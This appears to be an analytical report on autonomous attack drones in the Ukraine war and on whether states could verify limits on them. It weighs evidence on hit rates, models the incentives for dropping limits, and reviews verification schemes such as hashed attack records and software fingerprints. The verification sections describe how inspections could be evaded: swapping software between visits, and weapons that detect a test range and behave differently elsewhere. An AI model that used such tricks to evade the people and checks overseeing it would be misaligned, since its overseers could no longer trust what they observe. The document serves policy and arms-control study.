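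The table also includes a figure from a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a self-guiding quadcopter made by a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. DroneXL (2026) reported the pamphlet's contents in January.

| Drones | Basis of the figure | Success or hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most cheap first-person-view drones, flown by hand | Interviews with front-line operators, March 2025 | 10–15% |
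| The same drones with highly skilled pilots | The same interviews | 30–50% |
| Drones that guide themselves to a target an operator has confirmed | Interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, March 2025 | 70–80% |
| Bumblebee, guiding itself on the final approach | Sales pamphlet, reported January 2026 | Over 70% |

None of these figures comes with a count of sorties, and the companies that sell guidance had a reason to give high ones. In the interviews, a success meant landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may not destroy it. In one case, the Bumblebee's software steered it into the wall of a warehouse that human-piloted drones had missed, but nobody could tell whether it had harmed the soldiers inside, according to a New York Times account in the AI Incident Database.

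The success rates may also cover different parts of a mission. Those for hand-flown drones appear to cover the whole mission, including drones lost on the way. Self-guidance starts only after the target is in view and an operator has confirmed it, and the 70 to 80 per cent rate for self-guided drones may count only those that reach that point. If so, and if half of the drones launched get that far, for example, 35 to 40 per cent of launches would succeed.

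Jajcay's record of a Ukrainian drone team allows a rough check on whether onboard guidance could triple or quadruple the success rate. Of every 100 sorties, 43 hit and exploded, and interference stopped 37. The team therefore succeeded in 43 of the 63 sorties that interference did not stop, or 68 per cent. If onboard guidance had rescued the other 37 and they had succeeded at the same rate, the team's overall success rate would have risen from 43 to 68 per cent. That is a large gain, but only 1.6 times the original rate.

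Wide adoption also suggests the benefit is real. Trench Art, a military newsletter, argued in July 2026 that Jajcay's pessimism was justified at the time but that onboard guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. Onboard guidance spread to Ukraine's short-range drones in 2025 and its medium-range drones in 2026. Russia equips every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, with software that completes an attack if the signal drops.

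A person chose the target in all these cases. The results are a good reason to let drones finish approved attacks, but they do not show what an army would gain by letting drones find their own targets.

### Selecting a new target

Nobody appears to have published data showing that drones that choose their own targets hit more enemy targets than drones that finish approved attacks. The few known cases have small or disputed results.

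The Ukrainian test of ten drones with no link, described by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, is the only test with both a launch count and a result. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* recounts that pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck". If each of the three hits took one drone, the success rate was 30 per cent. With only ten drones, the true rate could plausibly be between 7 and 65 per cent, a range that includes the rates of both ordinary and highly skilled human pilots. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) also notes that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots.

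A better-documented case is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on findings by Ukrainian officials and forensic experts. About six Molniya drones flew in a group without transmitting radio signals. They had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that the Nvidia computer is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers, so hardware is not much of a barrier to other armies either.

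Ukrainian experts believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where its software picks something to hit, such as a propane tank. This gives the software less choice than searching a district for anything worth attacking. If the operator approved the whole station as a target, the software chose only where to strike it, but if the operator approved the station only as a place to search, the software selected the target. The difference matters legally, but it may not be possible to tell from the wreckage what the operator approved.

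The technology also performed poorly in the attack. The drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, and its debris killed the three people, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Some of the other AI-equipped drones failed to detonate. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country has been testing drones that choose their own targets in Crimea, but no hit rate or comparable result is public.

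Militaries that accept fewer limits may gain an advantage, even though there are no data to show it. A drone that is allowed to select targets can hit a missile launcher that drives into view after the link fails, whereas a restricted drone cannot. To judge the gain, an army would need to measure how often this happens and how often the drone mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

### Does fighting without limits teach faster?

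Developers of AI weapons learn from combat. According to Calibre Defence, early adoption gives the V2U's makers a real advantage because they can collect operational data to train the next version. iHLS, a trade site, reports that Russia tests between 20 and 50 V2Us a day and updates their software every week. The report is thinly sourced, but its figures imply roughly 140 to 350 flights for each version of the software. Engineers would need the results of nearly 400 attacks with each version to detect reliably that an update had raised the hit rate from 50 to 60 per cent.

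To learn from their attacks, militaries would also need to see what happened. A V2U without a modem has no control link to jam, but it also cannot send back video or report what it hit, which would be the easiest source of that information. Another drone can film the attack, and a reconnaissance version of the V2U lands by parachute and can bring its recordings home.

Ukraine may learn more from some of these drones than Russia does. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view its stored images of the terrain and examine its code. They said the code showed the kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. An army can use that information to decide which of its vehicles to disguise first.

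Drones with a person in charge also produce combat experience, often more than drones that attack alone. Rozouvan reports that Ukraine used over 10,000 Hornets, American-made loitering munitions, in three months of 2026. That is about 110 a day, more than twice the highest estimate for the V2U, and most of the strikes used AI guidance. When an operator accepts or rejects a target that the software has proposed, the decision also labels the picture for training, which doesn't happen when a drone attacks alone.

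Bondar and Mande's own remedy would let the United States keep its limits. They want American forces to experiment with autonomy in controlled training and exercises, and to analyse where it fails. The plan's weakness is that an exercise may not include the tricks of a real enemy. In 2026, Russian crews began covering their trucks in white zebra stripes and leaf patterns to confuse Ukraine's drones. Few test planners would have thought of that, but Ukraine discovered it while its operators were still approving strikes.

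### Other explanations for success and restraint

An army that puts fewer limits on its drones may win for other reasons. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets, an older and more sophisticated loitering munition. A basic Molniya initially cost about $300, and a Lancet about $50,000. CSIS concludes that simplicity, speed and scale matter more to Russia's results than formal autonomy. It also credits private drone schools, which quickly get soldiers' feedback to engineers.

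Pilot skill has a large effect too. According to the interview estimates, a highly skilled pilot succeeds about three times as often as an ordinary one with the same kind of drone. Onboard guidance can partly replace that skill. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, cites data suggesting that guidance makes inexperienced operators up to four times as effective. Guidance also helps while the link is working, because pilots may see their video two or three seconds late, which makes a moving car much harder to hit. Hit rates for guided drones therefore reflect both better flying and the ability to keep going after losing the link. Fibre-optic cable can also improve an army's results without changing what its drones are allowed to decide.

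Immature technology often explains restraint better than rules do. In March 2025, CSIS found that true autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because the technology was not good enough. That June, the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify their targets.

Russia's record supports the same conclusion. The drone maker Kronshtadt had promoted swarms since 2021, with leadership passing from one aircraft to another in flight, but fewer rules did not produce a working swarm. CSIS found no evidence that Russia had ever used one, although Russia readily sends half-finished systems into combat. Most of Russia's successful attack drones still rely on an operator to pick the target. The Molniya's standard software follows a moving patch of high contrast that its operator has marked, without recognising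 what the target is.

By 2026, rules had begun to matter more. In an interview for *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov described drones that can recognise and attack a target without an operator. But the corps' policy is that only the operator decides to strike. One reason the officer gave was that the corps did not want to rely too heavily on AI.

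That campaign is the nearest thing to a test of whether requiring operator approval holds an army back. Azov uses drones, including modified Hornets, to hunt trucks and fuel tankers up to 250 kilometres away. The Hornet requests clearance from its operator and then completes the attack by itself, according to EurAsian Times (2026). It can communicate by satellite and on radio frequencies that many Russian jammers cannot disrupt. The officer says the strikes have caused severe fuel shortages in Crimea. The officer helps run the campaign and so has an interest in its reputation, but it is at least clear that operator approval has not made the campaign impractical.

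The officer also estimates that electronic warfare makes up only about 10 per cent of Russia's effort against drones. The rest includes nets, interceptor drones and soldiers with shotguns posted every 50 metres along critical roads. Those defences work just as well against a drone with no link, and the V2U cruises at only about 60 kilometres an hour. An army gains less by making its drones independent of the link when jamming is a small part of the enemy's defence.

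### Wrong targets, deception and trust

Opponents of unsupervised attacks argue that such attacks are bad for the army that makes them as well as for civilians. Schwencke (2026) argues in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* that norms are not the only reason to prefer human supervision. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, accepts in a 2026 paper that lost communications are the strongest military reason for autonomy, but argues that autonomy is also most dangerous when communications are lost, because nobody can correct a mistake.

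The number of mistakes depends on where the software is used as well as on the software itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a program attacks 90 per cent of the military trucks it sees and wrongly attacks 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It will make more wrongful attacks in places where it sees more civilian trucks.

| Area | Military trucks | Civilian trucks | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
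|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the front | 900 | 100 | 810 | 5 | Under 1% |
| Far behind it | 100 | 900 | 90 | 45 | 33% |

An army could test this drone near the front, find that it works very well and then send it 200 kilometres further, where one attack in three would hit civilians. The calculation also shows that letting the drone select new targets is easiest to justify in places with many enemy vehicles and almost nobody else. Even there, friendly troops may be nearby. Both armies in Ukraine drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a program trained only to recognise a type of vehicle cannot tell which side it belongs to.

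The error rates can change without warning. ARI explains that machine-learning systems can give confident wrong answers when conditions differ from their training. For example, a program trained on aerial pictures of Houston would do poorly over Germany or Russia. A human crew can hold off if they see something odd through the camera, but a drone without a link has only its own measure of confidence, which may stay high even when it is wrong.

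An enemy will also try to cause mistakes by painting vehicles, building decoys or corrupting the software's training data. A paint pattern that fools one pilot may not fool the next, but drones with the same software share its weaknesses, so a pattern that fools one may fool them all until someone notices and writes an update. Noticing the problem takes longer when the drones cannot report back.

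Mistaken strikes can harm an army beyond the damage they do directly. Fear of such mistakes kept the LOCAAS weapon out of service. Commanders whose troops have come under fire from their own drones may stop using them, and the army then loses the correct strikes as well. An ally may stop letting the army use a base. For Ukraine, which depends on foreign weapons and money, losing an ally's support could outweigh the benefit of destroying many trucks.

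Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators feel pressure to defer to the machine. If operators approve whatever the software proposes, removing them changes little. ARI shares the concern about rubber-stamping but proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous attack. Defensive systems that need to react faster would be exempt, and commanders could obtain waivers. The minimum helps only if the person decides before the link fails, because afterward the operator cannot see or stop the drone.

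### Weapons that nobody can recall

A government that agrees to a ceasefire has to be able to stop its own attacks, but it cannot call back a V2U that has no modem. The problem lasts about an hour with the present version, which runs out of power after flying 60 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour. A commander who knew that a ceasefire would begin at midnight could stop launching at eleven, or set the weapons to lock themselves at midnight. Neither precaution would help if leaders agreed by telephone to stop the shooting at once.

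The danger grows the longer a weapon can operate. An armed underwater vehicle that waits off a port for three weeks could sink a ship after a crisis has ended. The other government would have to decide whether the attack was ordered, accidental or a breach of the agreement. It might not believe the true explanation, especially if the attacker could not provide a record of what the weapon had done.

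Some strategists see an advantage in weapons that cannot be called off. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Similarly, a state could announce that its drones will attack any armoured column that crosses a certain river, even if an enemy jams every link and kills the commanders. The enemy could then not expect to prevent the attack by cutting communications, and might decide not to cross.

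The threat works only if the enemy knows about it and believes it is irreversible, but a software setting is hard to show to an enemy. The enemy also has to be safe if it stays on its own side. If the drones might mistake a refugee convoy for an armoured column, or attack a column that has turned back, the enemy gains less by complying. And if both states make the same commitment, neither can back down. A drone that is allowed to finish attacks on approved targets after losing its link already provides some deterrence, because jamming does not stop it.

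Evidence from war games is sparse. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND Corporation study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game in which human players managed a fictional conflict where both sides used autonomous systems. To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had, which fits the argument about commitment. But the speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that both effects are possible but not how likely either would be in a real crisis.

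### When dropping the limit pays

Whether a state should follow a rival that drops its limits depends on how the gains compare with the costs. Suppose two states, A and B, already let their drones finish approved attacks. Each has to decide whether to let them select new targets after link loss as well. Four quantities matter:

- G is the military gain to a state that drops the limit, and an equal loss to its rival.
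- C is the cost to that state of wrong targets, friendly fire and lost trust.
- E is the harm to each side from the added risk of unwanted escalation, for every state that drops the limit.
- X is any further harm to each side if both have dropped it, because two forces that nobody can recall may set each other off.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −G − E; B: G − C − E |
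| A drops the limit | A: G − C − E; B: −G − E | A and B each: −C − 2E − X |

Dropping its limit improves A's position by G − C − E if B keeps its own limit, and by G − C − E − X if B has already dropped it. The next table gives both amounts for four sets of invented values.

| Assumption | G | C | E | X | A's gain from dropping if B keeps | A's gain from dropping if B drops | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
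| Large gain, low costs | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +4 | +4 | Drop, whatever B does |
| Small gain | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Keep, whatever B does |
| Large gain, but two such forces are very dangerous together | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | +4 | −2 | Do the opposite of B |
| The gain is small unless B drops its limit | 2, rising to 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +3 | Do the same as B |

Only the first set of assumptions creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by dropping its limit whatever the rival does. Each ends up at −3, but both would have stayed at zero if they had kept their limits.

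When dropping the limit brings only a small gain, A should keep its limit even if B drops its own, because A then loses 3 by keeping the limit and 4 by dropping it. A rival's dangerous weapon is a reason to build nets, interceptors and decoys against it, but a reason to copy it only if the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

The third set is the game of chicken, which gives some support to the argument for irrevocable weapons. If one state drops its limit first and can prove that it will not restore it, its rival does better by keeping its own limit. The danger is that both states try this at the same time.

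In the last set, the two sides compete on speed. If B's drones start attacking so quickly that A's crews cannot approve targets in time, requiring human approval puts A at a greater disadvantage than before. A would then prefer that both sides keep their limits, but would drop its own if B did so first.

The evidence from Ukraine on finishing approved attacks fits the first set fairly well. The gain is large, the added cost is modest, and both sides have adopted the practice. Nobody has measured G for selecting new targets. Ten drones near Bakhmut and a crash in Zaporizhzhia are too little evidence to show that G exceeds C and E, and learning from use would raise G only if developers can see what their drones did.

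The values also differ between states. A country fighting for survival on an emptied battlefield may put G high and C low, while one with bases on allied soil has more to lose from a single mistake. To prepare for a rival that moves first, the second country can still develop and test the function but leave it switched off, much as the Azov officer describes. However, a rival cannot tell from outside the drone whether the function is on.

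## Could states check each other's limits?

Two drones from the same production line can have the same appearance, camera and warhead, and differ only in a stored setting that determines whether they may search for new targets after link loss. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) notes that lethal autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that a person normally controls. A state that kept its own limit would therefore have trouble finding out whether its rival had done the same.

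The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. A link-loss setting is software, so inspectors could not check it by measuring radiation.

Inspectors could read the code instead, but a state could reasonably refuse because the code shows how its weapon recognises targets and what makes it abort. A rival who learned that a drone breaks off after ten seconds without a link would know how long to jam it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses.

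Even full access would give only brief assurance, because a technician can load different software as soon as the inspectors leave. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the software update problem. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are much more optimistic about rules for data centres, which stay in one place.

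### Records of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) accepted that it was "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon had no hidden autonomous option. They proposed checking attacks instead. Their treaty would require a person to select each target and order each attack, and would let an international body check the evidence afterwards.

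The control station would record the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. A tamper-proof device, called a glass box because its design would be public, would then compute a hash of the record. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original. The state would keep the record, and the treaty body would collect only the hash, which reveals nothing about the attack. If the body later asked for the record, it could compute the record's hash and check whether it matched the one collected earlier.

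Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests that a state wait months, though not much more than a year, before handing over a record, so that an enemy can no longer use it. The body would choose attacks at random or follow up suspicious ones, such as a swarm attack that would have needed an unrealistic number of operators. If one attack in 20 broke the rule, a random sample of 60 attacks would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation.

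The scheme would need changes to cover attacks after link loss. A second glass box, on the weapon, logs the moment of firing. It also receives the control station's hash immediately after the engagement, which proves that the link was working. A drone that finished an approved attack without a link would fail this test, even though a person had chosen its target. The station could instead send the hash when the operator approves the target. If the link failed 20 seconds after approval and the drone fired 50 seconds later, the records in the two boxes would show a 70-second gap between approval and firing.

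This works for a drone that fires a missile and returns, but a loitering munition destroys its box on impact. Altmann proposes that these weapons send their data to the control station before they strike, but they cannot do so without a link. Without one, the state could prove that a person had approved an attack on a truck, but not that the munition hit that truck. Investigators could compare the approved location with the crater's, which would reveal a strike several kilometres away but probably not one on the wrong vehicle in the same street.

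A matching hash also proves only that nobody changed the record after the box sealed it. An operator might still have approved whatever the software proposed, or the state might have flown other weapons that it never registered. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

### Which software flew?

Hashes can also serve as fingerprints for software. Mittelsteadt (2021) shows in *AI Verification* how a common hash function reduces the nearly 40,000 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Inspectors who have examined a program can keep its hash and use it to recognise the program later without holding a copy.

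Suppose a drone's version A attacks only approved targets after link loss, while version B may also select new ones.

| Day | Software on the drone | Event | Inspectors' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | Inspectors examine the software | Fingerprint of A |
| Tuesday | B | Technicians replace A with B | None |
| Wednesday | B | The drone loses its link, fires at a target it selected itself and flies home | None |
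| Thursday | A | Technicians put A back | None |
| Friday | A | Inspectors return | Fingerprint of A again |

Both fingerprints are genuine, but the inspectors would be wrong to conclude that A flew on Wednesday. They could be misled even without the swap if the fingerprint left out the stored settings, which an operator can change without altering the program.

Mittelsteadt suggests fitting the drone with a device that periodically hashes the drone's software and broadcasts the result. On Wednesday, jamming could have blocked the broadcast, and any signal that got out would have helped an enemy find the drone. The device might also hash a stored copy of A while the processor ran B.

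A protected chip that logged every program the drone loaded would be better, because its log would show program B on Friday. Harack and colleagues discuss ledgers of this kind, but they say the hardware for proving what a weapon has loaded is speculative. The log would also cover only drones that carried the chip, and a state could hide others.

### Showing behaviour without showing the code

A state could instead invite observers to a test range, let them decide when to jam the link, and show that the drone does not attack vehicles that nobody has approved as targets. Altmann wants a treaty to oblige states to accept observers at military manoeuvres, which could include such trials. A successful trial would show only that one drone, as configured that day, behaved properly under those conditions. Twenty trials without a wrongful attack would still be consistent with a failure rate of up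 to 14 per cent. The software could also recognise the range from its coordinates and behave differently elsewhere, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when they detected emissions tests.

Demonstrations also reveal secrets, because observers with a stopwatch can measure how long the drone waits before it aborts. The host could set a different delay for the demonstration, but the observers would then see a configuration that the host does not use in operations.

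A simulation could cover far more cases without letting observers time the system's responses. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a neutral data centre where a testing program that both sides have inspected runs on one side's secret data and releases only the result. The company Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this with private data. For a weapon, the program could simulate thousands of lost links and report only whether the software ever attacked an unapproved target. Harack warns that current confidential-computing hardware is not designed to withstand a great power trying to break in. The result would also apply only to the copy of the software that the state submitted.

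Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors examine only the subsystem that releases the weapon and trace where its commands can come from, while the navigation and sensor software stays closed to them. If the wiring carried firing commands only from the operator's radio, no onboard software could fire the weapon by itself. A computer on the ground could still send the command, as Harack and colleagues point out, but it would need a working link.

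This limit would be harder to undo secretly because rewiring a fleet takes longer than changing a setting. But the limit that is easiest to verify is stricter than most militaries would accept, because it would also stop a drone from firing at an approved target after link loss. To allow such shots, designers would have to store the approval on board, and inspectors would again depend on software.

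### Captured weapons

In war, investigators can gather some evidence without the owner's cooperation by recovering flight logs, images and components from downed drones. Kallenborn wants governments and other organisations to fund research into doing this better. Some captured V2Us had no receiver, so they could not have received orders after launch, but a person could still have chosen their targets beforehand.

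Kallenborn also considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a weapon lacks autonomous capabilities, which seems too confident. Mittelsteadt notes that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones, and the Harpy has been finding radars by itself since the early 1990s.

Captured weapons would be more useful if states had already declared the fingerprints of their approved software. In the example, a drone shot down on Wednesday would have contained version B, and its mismatch with the declared fingerprint would have been strong evidence of a breach. The owner could still accuse the captors of tampering. Armies also encrypt drones' memory or make drones self-destruct to keep enemies from copying them, which would hide or destroy the evidence. Ideally, Harack and colleagues would like a fingerprint that investigators can read from wreckage without recovering the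 software.

All this evidence comes after an attack. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, held that verification should detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. A state could change a setting on thousands of drones overnight, so records that arrive a year later would fail that standard. Gubrud and Altmann expected earlier warning from the large-scale development and testing that effective autonomous weapons would need. Armies now use drones with most of the same functions every day, and a test of the remaining functions can look like an ordinary mission, so this argument is less persuasive than it was in 2013.

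### Declarations and binding limits

Confidence-building measures are steps states take to make their conduct more predictable, such as announcing exercises or sharing information. A government could declare, without allowing inspections, that its drones do not select new targets after link loss. According to an article in Lawfare, non-binding measures of this kind need no approval from the US Congress.

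The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommends agreeing in advance on possible exclusion zones for armed unmanned vehicles and on a way to signal that an operator has lost control of one. It suggests that states adopt such measures unilaterally if the United States and China cannot agree. In peacetime, a drone could broadcast a military equivalent of civil aviation's 7400 code to warn a neighbouring country that it is approaching and astray, as the Reaper heading for Tajikistan was in 2009. An enemy could use the same signal in combat to identify drones that nobody can control.

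Older agreements do not always cover unmanned vehicles. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes a Russian fighter dumping fuel and flying in front of a drone, actions that would have broken a US–Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had been crewed. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues for a new agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.

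States could also exchange incident reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that shared, anonymous reporting channels can build trust without revealing highly sensitive information. If Congress creates the proposed repository of weapon failures, the Pentagon could share selected entries, such as a case in which a drone regained permission to attack sooner than it should have. The other side would learn that the Pentagon looks for such faults and corrects some of them, but it would not learn about failures the Pentagon had missed or left out.

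Buyers can demand more than rivals can. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises a proposal for African states to require arms suppliers to declare autonomous functions, allow checks at delivery and after updates, and report incidents. Regional assessors would share the work. Before paying, a buyer could jam a drone's link and see what the drone does. This would test the supplier's claims, but it wouldn't show whether the buyer later changed the settings.

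Unlike a declaration, a treaty creates a legal duty, but it may provide no better evidence that states comply. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 arms control agreements it examined had no oversight. Governments also might not use the inspection rights they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has taken place.

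Governments also have to agree on how much checking is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty. The two governments also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

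Political support for even voluntary commitments on military AI is weak. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a joint declaration at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At the UN talks in September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt a draft text that recognises the need for human control. Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states go ahead with a treaty without the major powers, as 111 states did when they signed the ban on cluster munitions. Such a treaty might mean that autonomous attacks do more damage to an attacker's reputation, but it would not bind the states most likely to carry them out.

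### Can a limit hold without verification?

Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, even though neither ban has compliance measures.

A military may also keep a limit because breaking it would endanger its own forces. The United States decided against fielding the LOCAAS search weapon even though no treaty prohibited it. It did field the CAPTOR mine of 1979, which chose its own targets, but it kept the risks low. Work explains that the mine released its torpedo only at submarines, not at surface ships, and that friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and stayed away. The US Navy had reason to keep those limits whatever the Soviet Union did. The risk of friendly fire gives commanders today a similar reason to require an operator's approval.

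But a military can lose interest in a limit. Better target recognition would weaken the reason for rejecting LOCAAS, and heavier jamming would make it harder to keep a person involved. Dumdum bullets offer little military advantage, but Gubrud and Altmann thought that some fully autonomous weapons could be very important militarily. Altmann also warns that even honest states may secretly keep banned weapons if they fear that others are doing so. Scenario exercises described in War on the Rocks indicate that confidence-building measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when that fear is greatest.

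Better verification would not always keep states from abandoning a limit. In the 1930s, the main naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Violations were easy to see, but a submarine that obeyed the rule by surfacing to give a warning was easy to attack. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

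A ban on all attacks after link loss would come under similar pressure, because an army that obeyed it would lose many strikes to jamming. A rule that let drones finish approved attacks would be easier to obey in wartime, because an army would be tempted to break it only if the gains from letting drones choose their own targets outweighed the drones' mistakes.
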